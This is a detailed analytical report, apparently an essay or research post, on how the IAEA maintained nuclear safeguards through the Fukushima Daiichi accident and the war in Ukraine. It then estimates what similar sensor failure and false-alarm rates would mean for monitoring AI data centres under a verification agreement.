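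Bigger batteries would have saved only part of the record, because inspectors did not return until October 2011, more than 200 days after the accident. Even with unlimited power, a camera with no data link and the 100 days of storage in the IAEA's 2002 guidelines would have run out of space in June.

The IAEA opened a separate anomaly for each facility, because knowing why the cameras had stopped did not establish where the fuel was. This let the agency close the easy cases without waiting for the hard ones.

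There was no precedent to follow. Chernobyl, the only comparable accident, happened in 1986, and Ukraine's safeguards agreement came into force in 1998.

While inspectors could not enter the site, the agency listed the ways someone could divert the fuel and looked for other ways to detect them. It studied satellite images and public information about the plant. It also carried out more inspections in the rest of Japan, including extra visits under the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places than the basic safeguards agreement. The extra visits made sense because anyone who took fuel from Fukushima would have had to bring it to a plant that could extract the plutonium, and inspectors could look for signs of it there.

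The first team arrived in October 2011 and went to the least damaged facilities, which were Units 5 and 6, the common pond and the cask building. They installed new cameras, and checked and replaced seals where they could. They could not yet re-verify the fuel in the ponds or reach the cores of Units 5 and 6, so they left that material under surveillance. Radiation measurements they took at several places on the site confirmed why people had to stay out of some areas, including Units 1 to 4. Until then, the agency had relied largely on what Japan had told it about these restrictions.

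### Three groups of fuel

The IAEA divided the material by how hard it was to reach. About 70% was in the four accessible facilities, about 20% in the ponds of the damaged Units 1 to 4, and about 10% in the melted cores. The counts that Murray and colleagues give for each unit produce this breakdown:

| Location in March 2011 | Assemblies | Share | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units 5 and 6, common pond, dry casks | 10,029 | 69% | Re-verified within four years |
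| Unit 4 pond | 1,535 | 10% | Re-verified by the end of 2014 |
| Unit 3 pond | 566 | 4% | Re-verified by 2021 |
| Unit 2 pond | 615 | 4% | 126 assemblies removed |
| Unit 1 pond | 392 | 3% | Removal not yet begun |
| Cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 | 1,496 | 10% | About 0.9 grams removed |

In the accessible facilities, inspectors could not measure the fuel until the cranes and fuel-handling machines worked again. Meanwhile, the new cameras and seals showed that nothing had left since October 2011. After the measurements, the agency resolved the anomalies at all four facilities and resumed routine inspections.

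These measurements also covered the seven months without cameras. The reactors had stopped producing spent fuel, so the number of assemblies to find was fixed. Someone could in theory have removed an assembly and returned it before October, but would have gained nothing, because extracting the plutonium destroys the assembly. At Karachi the number was not fixed, because Pakistan could make fuel that the IAEA had never counted.

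Unit 4 had the fullest pond of the damaged reactors because TEPCO had unloaded the whole core into it for maintenance. TEPCO built a new cover with its own fuel-handling equipment and began moving fuel to the common pond in November 2013. The first cask held 22 unused assemblies. IAEA cameras recorded the casks leaving Unit 4 and workers unloading them at the common pond, where inspectors verified the fuel. According to *Current Status of Safeguards at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, some of the fuel went to the pond at Unit 6. By December 2014 the Unit 4 pond was empty, and the agency resolved that anomaly too.

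The transfers from Unit 3 ran from April 2019 to February 2021. When they ended, the IAEA had re-verified over 80% of the fuel on the site (83% by the counts in the table), up from 79% at the end of 2014. Murray and colleagues write that the IAEA had re-verified about half of the undamaged fuel in the ponds of Units 1 to 4 by 2021, but their counts give 68%.

### The ponds of Units 2 and 1

Unit 2 had no hydrogen explosion, so its building is mostly intact, but the area around the spent fuel pool is highly radioactive. TEPCO built a platform next to the building, cut an opening in the wall, and installed remotely controlled cranes. Fuel removal started on 2 June 2026 (TEPCO, *Fuel Removal from Unit 2 Spent Fuel Pool*), more than eight years later than first planned (Jiji Press, *Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool to Begin Tues*, 2026).

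By 19 October, TEPCO had moved 126 of the 615 assemblies. It then stopped to inspect the equipment and make room in the common pond, and planned to restart in about spring 2027, according to Jiji Press' *２号機燃料取り出し「順調」*. TEPCO aims to finish by March 2029. At the 2026 pace of about 28 assemblies a month, the remaining 489 would take 17 to 18 months, so if TEPCO restarted in April 2027, it would finish around September 2028. Another pause as long as this one would use up almost all of the margin.

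Space in the common pond also limits how fast the IAEA can re-verify fuel. To free up room, TEPCO moves older fuel into dry casks, and by 2021 it had filled 28 of them with 1,625 assemblies. Inspectors cannot look inside a closed cask, so before closure the IAEA requires a stricter test that can detect missing fuel rods. The agency chose a digital viewer that analyses the Cherenkov glow of the fuel. Inspectors can use it after workers have loaded the cask, so each assembly does not have to be moved to an underwater detector.

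Unit 1 is further behind. Rubble from the hydrogen explosion still covers its upper floors, and 392 assemblies lie in the pond below. TEPCO finished a retractable roof over the building in January 2026 and planned to install a crane to clear the rubble (American Nuclear Society, *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident*). TEPCO also has to build more storage for the radioactive waste (Suzuki 2026, *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*). It plans to begin removing the fuel between April 2027 and March 2029. The government aims to empty the ponds of all six reactors by the end of 2031 (Team for Countermeasures for Decommissioning, Contaminated Water and Treated Water 2025, *東京電力福島第一原子力発電所の廃炉・汚染水・処理水対策について*).

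If TEPCO meets that target, the IAEA will be able to re-verify about 90% of the site's fuel. By then, some assemblies from Unit 1 will have gone about 20 years without a measurement.

### Measuring fuel under rubble

Inspectors normally check spent fuel in a pond by looking for its Cherenkov light. Rubble and deposits on top of some assemblies from Unit 3 hid this light, so an inspector who saw none could not tell whether the item was dirty fuel or a dummy.

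The IAEA responded with a two-step check. Inspectors first examined every assembly with a new digital viewer, still in the final stage of development. The viewer combines several images to bring out a faint glow and saves them so another inspector can review them later. Inspectors then grouped the assemblies whose glow was hidden and tested that group with an underwater gamma detector.

The second group affected the statistics as well as the measurement. Inspectors who take a random sample from a pond assume that the test works equally well on every item, but a state hiding dummies would put them among the assemblies whose light nobody expected to see.

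Unused fuel from the same pond gives off no Cherenkov light of its own, so inspectors usually rely on its serial number. On some assemblies, hard deposits covered the number, and inspectors could not read it even with an underwater camera. The agency modified its gamma detector to detect uranium-235, whose main gamma rays are so weak that about five centimetres of water stops half of them. Inspectors in Japan had never measured unused fuel under water before. TEPCO later found a way to remove the deposits, which made the numbers readable.

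Murray and colleagues write that these methods are considered to give results equivalent to the normal ones. That seems fair for the main question of whether each item is fuel, but the uranium test could not show which assembly it was measuring, and neither gamma test would reveal a few missing rods. The IAEA has not published how many assemblies needed these methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the Unit 3 result depends on them. Fuel from Unit 1 may be harder still to verify, since rubble fell into that pond too.

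### Melted cores

The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 held 1,496 assemblies, including 32 in Unit 3 made from a mixture of uranium and plutonium. By a rough estimate, the assemblies averaged about a kilogram of plutonium each, or 1.5 tonnes altogether, which is nearly 190 significant quantities.

This fuel can no longer be counted, because it melted together with other parts of the reactors and some of it ran out of the bottom. One sample came from the floor of the pedestal, the structure underneath the reactor vessel. Seals show only whether someone opened a reactor, so even if the old ones survived, they no longer cover all the fuel.

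TEPCO has recovered only about 0.9 grams of fuel debris so far, in two attempts, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. The cores originally contained about 250 tonnes of uranium. In 2021 TEPCO expected to take the first small samples around 2022, but it succeeded only in November 2024. The second attempt, in April 2025, brought out a piece of 0.187 grams, about 5 by 4 millimetres, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025).

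On 2 October 2026, after four postponements, TEPCO put a 22-metre robotic arm into Unit 2, as Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reported. The arm will first clear obstacles and survey the inside, then collect a few grams of debris in 2027.

A few grams of this debris pose no proliferation risk, because a significant quantity of plutonium would take at least 1.3 tonnes of it, and more where it is mixed with steel or concrete. Accounting for the plutonium will become difficult when TEPCO removes debris by the tonne, because the IAEA will have to compare the amount it measures in the debris with a calculated estimate of the amount that was in the cores. A 5% error in either figure would be 75 kilograms, or about nine significant quantities, so accountancy alone could not show that nothing was missing.

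The IAEA aims to maintain confidence that the material is still inside the reactors and to apply safeguards to whatever comes out. It is keeping the anomaly at Unit 3 open until TEPCO has recovered the core and inspectors have re-verified it, even though the pond there is empty. By the same reasoning, the anomalies at Units 1 and 2 would stay open after their ponds are empty, possibly for decades.

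The IAEA has drawn on its experience at Fukushima Daiichi to write guidelines for safeguards at accident sites. It finished drafting them in 2024, and they were under review in mid-2025, according to the agency.

### Substitutes for a count

The IAEA could not count the fuel in Units 1 to 3, so it monitored the routes by which fuel could be removed. The explosions had left the ponds of Units 1 and 3 exposed, and the large cranes TEPCO had put up beside the buildings could have lifted a fuel assembly straight out of a pond.

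In mid-2014 the agency started watching the three units with outdoor cameras on a hillside facing them. It also built a radiation monitor for the same spot, with two neutron detectors and two gamma detectors. The monitor can detect someone lifting an unshielded assembly out of any of the three ponds. Both systems send data to the IAEA remotely.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a spent assembly gives 10 sieverts an hour at one metre, and the detector is 200 metres away. Distance alone reduces the dose rate to 0.25 millisieverts an hour, and the air absorbs perhaps half of that, which would still leave about a thousand times the natural background. The accident raised the background on the site, and moving contaminated rubble can change it, so gamma readings alone could be ambiguous. The neutron detectors help because spent fuel emits neutrons, while the caesium that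 causes most of the contamination does not.

A diverter would also have to remove about seven assemblies undetected to obtain a significant quantity of plutonium, since an assembly from a boiling-water reactor contains a little over a kilogram. A monitor that missed one lift in five at random would miss all seven only about once in 80,000 attempts, but a monitor that was out of order throughout would miss every one.

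Someone could defeat the monitor by putting the fuel in a heavy shielded cask, but they would need a large crane and a truck, which the cameras should pick up. The new roof over Unit 1, however, presumably hides its pond from the hillside cameras. The IAEA has therefore installed cameras on each new route by which TEPCO could remove material from the damaged reactors. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reported in *我が国における令和7年（2025年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026) that safeguards equipment for the fuel removal at Units 1 and 2 was installed during 2025.

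Inspectors also make short-notice visits. The Additional Protocol already let them visit any place on the site, but Article 4 does not allow such visits to be systematic, so the agency could not routinely return to the same buildings. Japan therefore invited regular visits under Article 8, which covers access that a state offers voluntarily. The two sides agreed on a list of places, and inspectors can ask on the day to see others, though safety checks may delay access. On these visits, they compare what is happening with the work TEPCO announced in advance.

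Satellite images can show a new crane or building, so the agency knows where to send inspectors or put a camera, but they can't show what is inside a truck.

### Why the IAEA kept its conclusion on Japan

The IAEA has concluded every year since 2003 that all nuclear material in Japan remained in peaceful activities, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). The agency continued to reach this conclusion after the accident, even with eight anomalies open in 2011.

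In its implementation report for 2014, the IAEA wrote that before it draws its annual conclusion, it needs to have "addressed all anomalies, discrepancies and inconsistencies". Apparently the agency can address an anomaly without resolving it, if it has covered the possible diversion routes and found no sign of a problem. This is reasonable, since otherwise a state could lose its good standing for decades because of a tsunami. But the annual conclusion therefore doesn't mean that inspectors have verified all the material.

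In the first three years after the accident, the fuel was protected mainly by being inaccessible. Published accounts mention no IAEA camera monitoring Units 1 to 3 between March 2011 and mid-2014, so the agency relied mainly on satellite images and information from TEPCO. But the radiation that kept inspectors out would also have kept out anyone trying to divert fuel, and the damaged buildings had no working equipment for moving it. Inspectors later accounted for every assembly from the Unit 3 pond, which supports the conclusion that no fuel was diverted, but for Unit 1 this is still an assumption.

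This protection weakens as the clean-up goes on, because any crane that TEPCO installs to move fuel into storage could also be used to divert it. Cameras and radiation monitors therefore matter more now than in 2011. According to the regulator, this equipment and extra safeguards activities specific to the site were largely what confirmed that nobody removed undeclared material from Units 1 to 3 in 2025.

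Little of the equipment would be there without Japan's cooperation. In 2012 Japan and the IAEA set up a task force that included TEPCO. The company shares its work plans, radiation surveys and robot videos, and Japan pays for an expert at the IAEA to work on the site. Pakistan argued for about two years over bundle counters and backup monitors for one reactor. If Japan had done the same, the IAEA would have had to rely on radiation and rubble to block access to the ponds while cranes were built around them.

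Cooperation was also easy for Japan, because it had little to hide and little to gain from the wrecked reactors. At the end of 2025 the country had about 213 tonnes of plutonium, most of it in fuel at power reactors, according to data from the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The 1.5 tonnes in the melted cores are less than 1% of that and far harder to reach. A government that wanted plutonium could have obtained it more easily elsewhere. This is a good reason to trust the conclusion about Fukushima, but it doesn't show how well the monitoring worked.

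If a country under suspicion had kept inspectors out for seven months, citing radiation, while the cameras were not working and no independent party had accounted for 14,633 fuel assemblies, it would probably have faced demands for a special investigation. The IAEA could have answered some of the doubts in the same way, by measuring the radiation itself and then the fuel as it came out, but it could not have waited 15 years for the fuel in Unit 1.

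## Ukraine from 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the IAEA lost contact with its equipment at two occupied sites and at first did not know whether the cameras there were still recording. At Fukushima Daiichi, by contrast, the agency's cameras had lost power and stopped recording.

Ukraine has 15 power reactors at four plants: Khmelnytskyy, Rivne, South Ukraine and Zaporizhzhya. A fifth site, Chornobyl, has three closed reactors, the reactor destroyed in the 1986 accident, and two facilities for processing and storing spent fuel. Before the war, unattended equipment at all five sites sent data to Vienna in real time. In an April 2022 report, the IAEA explained that it inspected facilities with working links less often. It therefore depended on the links most when the war made travel dangerous.

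### The interruptions

The IAEA reported that Russian forces held Chornobyl for five weeks, until 31 March. Russian forces also took Zaporizhzhya, Ukraine's largest nuclear plant, in early March. The table shows the four losses of the data link for which dates are public, and two later periods when Zaporizhzhya lost outside power.

| Site and dates | Data link | Outside power | Inspectors | Stored data |
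|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl, 27 February to 9 or 12 May 2022 (10 weeks) | Lost, partly restored in late April | Lost 9–14 March | Absent until 26 April | Recovered |
| Zaporizhzhya, early to mid-March 2022 | Lost | Reduced | Absent | Recovered |
| Zaporizhzhya, 30 May to 12 June 2022 (13 days) | Lost | Available | Absent | Recovered |
| Zaporizhzhya, 25 June to 1 July 2022 (6 days) | Lost | Available | Absent | Recovered |
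| Zaporizhzhya, 6 September to 9 November 2022 | Working | Lost four times | Present | Sent as normal |
| Zaporizhzhya, 4 July 2025 | Working | Lost for about four hours | Present | Sent as normal |

Some of the dates are approximate. On 8 March the IAEA announced that it had lost data transmission from Chornobyl, according to The Moscow Times' *IAEA Says Loses Contact With Chernobyl Nuclear Data Systems* (2022), but the agency's April report put the start of the loss at 27 February. Modern Power Systems (2022) puts the agency's announcement of the link's full restoration on 9 May, while Republic World's *IAEA restores remote transmission of safeguards data from Ukraine's Chernobyl plant* (2022) puts it on 12 May. No exact dates are available for the first loss at Zaporizhzhya, which the agency announced on 9 March. By the second half of the month, the IAEA was again receiving data from every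 plant except Chornobyl.

The end date of the next interruption is also disputed. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that runs the plant, said the connection resumed on 10 June, according to Interfax's *Zaporizhzhya NPP restores remote data transfer to IAEA after 10-day interruption* (2022), while the IAEA gave 12 June. Both dates could be right if the connection resumed two days before the agency was satisfied with the data.

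In March 2022 the IAEA did not know why the links had failed. In September the IAEA (2022) attributed the interruptions at both sites to service failures by local mobile and landline companies. Energoatom's *The connection between Zaporizhia NPP and IAEA is restored* (2022) attributes the loss of 25 June to the occupiers cutting off every Ukrainian mobile network in Enerhodar, the town beside the plant, including Vodafone, which carried the IAEA's data under contract. Bellona (2022), an environmental organisation, linked the loss of 30 May to Russian troops interrupting Vodafone's service. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *IAEA again loses connection to occupied Zaporizhia NPP*, the IAEA blamed the June loss on a disruption of the plant's communication systems and did not say who had caused it.

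If Energoatom was right, this was a common-cause failure. A second camera or a seal protects the record when one camera breaks, but staff in Vienna still receive nothing if all the data travel through one phone company and its service fails. The link to Zaporizhzhya was down for 19 of the 32 days between 30 May and 1 July.

The South Ukraine plant, which was not occupied, also briefly stopped sending data one weekend in 2022. The IAEA restored the connection by working remotely with the operator.

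### A lost link or a lost record

When Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, announced the loss of both links on 9 March, he said the equipment could store data on site. He did not know how much it could hold or whether the monitoring systems were still running, according to the IAEA's *Update 16* (2022). The agency could find out only by restoring the link or going to the site.

The IAEA restored the data link at Zaporizhzhya. After the interruption of 30 May, inspectors downloaded and reviewed the pictures the cameras had taken during it to confirm continuity of knowledge, according to Krever, in *IAEA says Russian-occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant has re-started remote data transmission*. Energoatom said that the plant's protected servers had kept all the data and that the IAEA had confirmed receiving them. The company had an interest in saying so, but the IAEA (2022) told its Board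 in September 2022 that it had ultimately recovered all safeguards data from both Zaporizhzhya and Chornobyl.

The servers were in a plant under military control, so the data needed some protection against tampering. If the cameras signed their pictures as the IAEA requires, someone with access to the server could have deleted pictures but could not have replaced them unnoticed. A complete series of signed pictures is therefore good evidence even from an occupied plant.

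Pictures that arrive late are still useful. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of spent fuel within three months, and all four interruptions were shorter than that. If someone had removed fuel on the first day of the 13-day gap, inspectors could have seen it in the pictures about two weeks later. They could not have raised the alarm during the removal, but reviewing pictures takes time even with a working link.

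The cameras could keep this record only while they had power and free storage. Chornobyl's data link had been down for 58 days when inspectors arrived. A camera with the 100 days of storage given in the agency's 2002 guidelines could have covered that gap, unless it took pictures more often than the storage was sized for. The IAEA has not published the Chornobyl cameras' settings.

"All safeguards data" could mean that the devices recorded without gaps, or only that the IAEA recovered everything they did record. The difference is probably small for Zaporizhzhya, where the IAEA reported no equipment faults. It could matter for Chornobyl, where technicians had to repair monitoring systems in April. The IAEA did not say what was wrong with those systems or for how long.

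The interruptions are barely visible in the agency's general statistics. It reported availability above 99% for the year to June 2022, a period that includes almost all of the interruptions. Either the agency does not count a lost link as a failure, or the Ukrainian systems were too small a share of its equipment to change the figure.

### Re-verification at Chornobyl

Chornobyl lost its grid connection on 9 March, ten days after the data link failed, so the power cut did not cause that first failure. The site ran on diesel generators until 14 March, according to the IAEA's *Update 22* (2022).

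To close this gap, IAEA inspectors visited on 26 and 27 April, verified the nuclear material, and re-established continuity of knowledge, rather than relying on stored pictures alone. They had good reason to check the material directly. Ukraine had formally reported to the agency on 25 February that it had lost control of the nuclear material at the site, so for five weeks the agency could not rely on the operator's records as much as usual.

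The agency has not published how many items the inspectors measured. A Cherenkov check of one pond of 1,000 assemblies could take one or two working days, so they probably measured a sample of items and checked seals. They made two more visits by early September to verify material and maintain equipment, and planned another that month.

On the April visit, technicians also upgraded the monitoring systems and installed a satellite link as a backup. The IAEA reported that data began to return that week, though the operator still had to complete the connection. By the May announcement, the IAEA had received complete data from every Ukrainian site with remote monitoring for the first time since the interruption began.

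The satellite route has since become more important because more spent fuel is arriving at Chornobyl. In 2022, Ukraine suspended transfers from its other plants to a new central store there, but it resumed them in the year to June 2025. The IAEA monitors the store with unattended equipment and remote transmission. The agency also expected to finish installing the supporting infrastructure for its equipment at the New Safe Confinement, the arch over the wrecked reactor, in 2026. The arch was damaged in 2025, and repairs could affect that schedule.

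### Zaporizhzhya without inspectors

After the link to Zaporizhzhya was restored in July 2022, the agency's main problem there was still that inspectors had not visited since before the war. Some checks cannot be done remotely. After each refuelling, inspectors must verify the reactor core before the operator closes the vessel. They must also verify the contents of a spent fuel cask before it leaves the area under surveillance, because it may never be reopened.

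Plants normally have a full inventory check every 12 months, and checks should be no more than 14 months apart. By mid-July 2022 the checks at two of Zaporizhzhya's six reactors were overdue. The operator had refuelled both and left them open so that inspectors could see the cores. Inspectors came at the beginning of September, about seven weeks late. They checked both reactors, the fresh fuel store and the dry store, where the casks had seals that the IAEA could not read remotely.

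The delay, which could have happened with every camera and seal working, kept the plant from closing and restarting the two reactors until the inspectors had finished. The IAEA also missed a deadline, which it said it would consider when it drew its annual conclusion on Ukraine.

Inspectors could reach the other plants, Khmelnytskyy, Rivne and South Ukraine, which were far from the front. By September 2022, they had made eight trips to these plants and verified seven refuelled cores and two transfers of spent fuel casks. For Zaporizhzhya, the agency bought more satellite images, including daily ones in the days before the September visit. These images could not show whether a core contained the declared fuel, and the agency used them mainly to see damage and prepare for inspections.

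The IAEA has kept staff at Zaporizhzhya since September 2022, which gives it a second way to resolve a lost link. By August 2025 it had teams continuously present at all five Ukrainian sites and scheduled safeguards inspectors to be among them whenever an inventory check or fuel transfer was due (IAEA, 2025). It still sent separate missions to install or maintain equipment when these teams could not do the work.

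Russia's occupation of Zaporizhzhya has complicated the IAEA's relationship with the plant's operator. Ukraine reported in March 2022 that it had lost control of the nuclear material there, yet its regulator continued to send the IAEA accounting reports for transfers at the plant. In October 2022 Ukraine complained that Russian workers were building a new structure at the dry store. An IAEA inspector on site had received technical details, but the agency is supposed to learn of such changes in advance, through an updated design declaration. The IAEA (2022) reported that November that it considered its safeguards at the store still adequate.

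In the summer of 2025 the plant still barred the agency's team from several places, including the western part of all six turbine halls. This mainly hampers the team's work on nuclear safety, since turbine halls do not normally hold fuel. The fighting was also delaying staff changes at the plant.

A backup satellite link had not been possible at Zaporizhzhya by September 2022, and one might not work well there anyway. In 2025 the team had continuing trouble with satellite phones and with equipment that relied on satellite positioning, although the on-site internet usually worked.

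### Attacks on the power supply

Zaporizhzhya lost all external power four times between 6 September and 9 November 2022, mainly because of shelling. One outage lasted from 2 to 5 November. Despite these outages and the plant's unreliable internet connection, the IAEA received all the data from every Ukrainian site during those two months.

Emergency diesel generators, or at one point a reactor that was still running, supplied the Zaporizhzhya plant with power. At Fukushima, by contrast, the earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami then disabled most of the generators. It is not clear from the IAEA's reports whether the cameras at Zaporizhzhya drew on the plant's supply or on their own batteries, so the monitoring may have depended partly on diesel, which both the Ukrainian and the Russian authorities delivered from October 2022.

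Later that November, all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants lost outside power at the same time (IAEA, 2023). Attacks in late 2024 further reduced the grid's ability to supply them, according to *UN Nuclear Agency Chief Voices Safety Concerns* (Ramachandran, 2025). By August 2025 Zaporizhzhya had depended on a single power line for more than three months. When that line failed on 4 July, the plant lost all outside power for the ninth time in the war and ran on diesel generators for more than three and a half hours. If the generators had not started, batteries that met only the three-hour minimum in the IAEA's 2002 guidelines would have run out before the line came back.

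Between 31 May and 29 August 2025, the IAEA again received all the data that its systems in Ukraine collected. Attacks on power lines have been much more frequent than known losses of safeguards data, probably because nuclear plants need backup electricity anyway to cool their fuel.

### What the IAEA concluded

In its reports on the war, the agency has consistently written that it found no sign of a proliferation concern in Ukraine, first in April, September and November 2022 and again in August 2025. In a September 2024 IAEA report on the first two years of its presence at Zaporizhzhya, Grossi wrote that the agency's inspections across the country were "ensuring that there is no diversion of nuclear material for military purposes".

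The IAEA draws its formal safeguards conclusions once a year. Nuclear Engineering International lists the 2024 conclusions by group of states and does not name Ukraine, but they imply that the IAEA found at least that Ukraine's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. The IAEA drew a conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had an old form of agreement for states with little or no nuclear material, which rules out Ukraine, with its 15 power reactors. Ukraine has both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Among states with both, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, and for 61 that the declared material had. Ukraine must be in one of these two groups.

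As in Japan, such a conclusion does not mean inspectors have measured everything. Even before 2022, the IAEA could not verify some material that Ukraine had reported as outside its control. In July 2022, Ukraine reported that three more locations in the south-east, which held small quantities, were outside its control. Stored pictures can fill a gap of days or weeks, but where inspectors have no access for years, the agency has to draw its conclusion without checking the material.

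## What such failure rates would mean for a monitored data centre

No international agreement appears to have put sensors in an AI data centre yet. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (August 2026), Perrigo described a small group of engineers still working on the technology. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, wrote in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the tools "aren't ready to deploy today". There is therefore no record of failures, and any estimate has to use figures from nuclear safeguards or assumed ones.

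Applying the IAEA's failure rates to data centres is reasonable because some of the proposed equipment is similar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident cameras modelled on the IAEA's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors install cameras aimed at the chips and jointly monitor the entrances, so that nobody can remove, add or modify chips unseen. Other proposals use power meters to check what the chips are doing.

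### Two failures a day

A data centre with 80,000 AI chips, eight to a server, would need 10,000 sensors at one per server. That is more than five times the number of cameras and other sensors the IAEA had worldwide in about 2016, not counting its seals.

With an MTBF of 150 months, the target the IAEA reported on in 2014, 10,000 sensors would have about 67 failures a month. That is 800 a year, or just over two a day. If the failure rate is constant, the site would have no failures on about 41 days of the year and five or more on about 26 days.

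The average number of sensors out of service is the number that fail each day times the number of days each stays down. If technicians repaired every sensor within a day, about two would be down at a time. With ten-day outages, 22 would be down. Outages average 45 days at a nuclear plant that inspectors visit every three months and that sends no data on equipment health, and at that length about 100 sensors would be down. A data centre has technicians on site all day, but an inspector might have to watch them work on a sealed sensor.

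The 150-month figure could be too high or too low for a data centre. A data centre is cooler, drier and less radioactive than a reactor containment, which should make failures rarer. But the figure covers whole systems with backup parts, and single sensors could fail more often. The IAEA's radio seals at Savannah River needed replacing about once every 41 months. At that rate, 10,000 sensors would need about 2,900 replacements a year, or eight a day. A manufacturer's figure would be a poor substitute for field data, since *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that computer hardware fails substantially more often than vendors specify.

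Data-centre engineers already make this calculation for their own equipment, and their results also depend heavily on the assumed lifetime. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), the first network link would fail in less than half an hour if each link lasted five years on average. But the cloud company Alibaba found that only 0.057% of such links failed in a month, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). That implies an average life of about 146 years and a first failure after about 13 hours in a cluster of that size.

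### The chance that an alert is real

A failed sensor goes silent, whereas a false alarm accuses somebody. Suppose that a smaller site has 1,000 sensors and that:

- each sensor gives one false alarm every five years
- the chance of a real violation is 1% a year
- a violation would set off one sensor, with a probability of 90%

All these inputs are illustrative. The site would have 200 false alarms a year and, on average, 0.009 real alerts. The chance that any given alert is real is

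0.009 / (200 + 0.009)

or about one in 22,000.

Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect sensor would increase the number of real alerts only from 0.009 to 0.01 a year. Fewer false alarms would help, but for half the alerts to be real, each sensor could give only one false alarm in about 111,000 years, a rate too low for any test to demonstrate.

If each alert took two person-days to investigate, the average for an IAEA inspection at a power reactor, this one site would need 400 person-days a year, more than 5% of the time the IAEA spent on all its inspections in 2015. Staff could probably clear most alerts remotely, but they would need the operator's help. In its implementation report for 2014, the IAEA (2015) wrote that resolving anomalies takes additional resources from both the agency and states, and that delays can keep it from meeting its technical objectives.

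An agreement might also limit the number of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union over a comprehensive nuclear test ban was mainly about inspection quotas, which mattered because seismometers could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. If an AI agreement allowed ten inspections a year and inspectors picked ten of the 200 alerts at random, they would have only a 5% chance of investigating a real one. The chance of catching a violation would fall from 90% to 4.5%.

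### False alarms in the first experiments

One false alarm per sensor every five years is a much lower rate than any researchers have measured on real AI hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He gave a detection model recordings of only the declared work, which was inference (running a small language model to produce text) and idling. The detection model then flagged any five-second window that looked different from those recordings, and three flagged windows out of five set off an alarm.

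The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which the GPU switched between inference and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a probe would give about 1,000 false alarms a year, or 5,000 times the rate assumed above. Because this estimate rests on a single alarm, its 95% interval is wide, from about 25 to 5,500 a year. But even at 25 a year per probe, 1,000 probes would give 25,000 false alarms a year.

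A slower alarm could be much more reliable, since inspectors do not need to know within three seconds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, using a power meter for a whole facility. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls regularly. Their software had a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, which would be almost three false alarms a day if the windows did not overlap. When the software combined the evidence over a day, the rate was 0.1% per day, or about one false alarm every 2.7 years. The daily test still detected at least 87% of the training runs that used the best disguise they found, although that disguise hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute windows.

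A rate of one every 2.7 years is close to the rate assumed above, and a site would need far fewer facility meters than probes. But Kimpson and colleagues tested the method only on simulated power data, and they warn that other loads with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

### Two sensors that must agree

Another way to reduce false alarms is to fit a second, independent sensor at each of the 1,000 points and investigate only when both alert within a day of each other. When one sensor gives a false alarm, the chance that its partner also gives one within a day before or after is 2 × 0.2/365, or about 0.11%. With 200 false alarms a year from the first set of sensors, the pairs would falsely agree about 0.2 times a year.

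If two sensors each detect 90% of violations independently, 81% of violations will trigger both. That share could rise to 90% if the sensors tend to miss the same violations, or fall to 80% if each tends to miss what the other catches. The loss of detection is therefore small if the 90% figure is right.

About one in 28 agreements between paired sensors would reflect a real violation, but there would be so few agreements that inspectors could check every one. With a quota of ten inspections a year, the pairs would catch about 81% of violations, compared with 4.5% for single sensors.

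However, sensors in the same room are rarely fully independent, because a power dip, a software update or a leaking cooling pipe could set off both. If 1% of the first sensors' false alarms came from an event that also set off the second sensor, there would be two more false agreements a year, and only about one agreement in 275 would be real.

A shorter time limit would not remove these shared false alarms. If the sensors had to agree within an hour, false agreements by chance would fall from 0.2 to about 0.01 a year, but shared causes would still produce two. Even with the longer limit, shared causes produce most of the false agreements once they account for more than about one false alarm in 900. No field data show what the share would be in a data centre, so the 1% is a guess. The nearest evidence is that hardware faults recur on the same machines. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes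 one server whose GPUs dropped out twice in about a month, and another where this happened three times in ten months. Two sensors that rely on the same faulty server could repeatedly give false alerts together.

### Repairs

The most common shared cause would probably be ordinary repairs. A technician who replaces a GPU opens the server, breaks the seal, appears on camera and removes a chip, which is what the proposed cameras are meant to detect.

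Studies of AI clusters give a rough idea of how often this would happen. If each of the 1,000 points is a server with eight GPUs, the site has 8,000 GPUs. The table scales the published rates to that size.

| Source | Equipment | Published rate | Events a year at this site |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DumpsterCluster* (2026) | 128 second-hand GPUs, with their processors and network cards | 8 part replacements in a year | 500 |
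| *ReviveMoE* (2026), on IBM's AI clusters | AI hardware, unit not given | 2–5% a month | 240–600, if the rate is per server |
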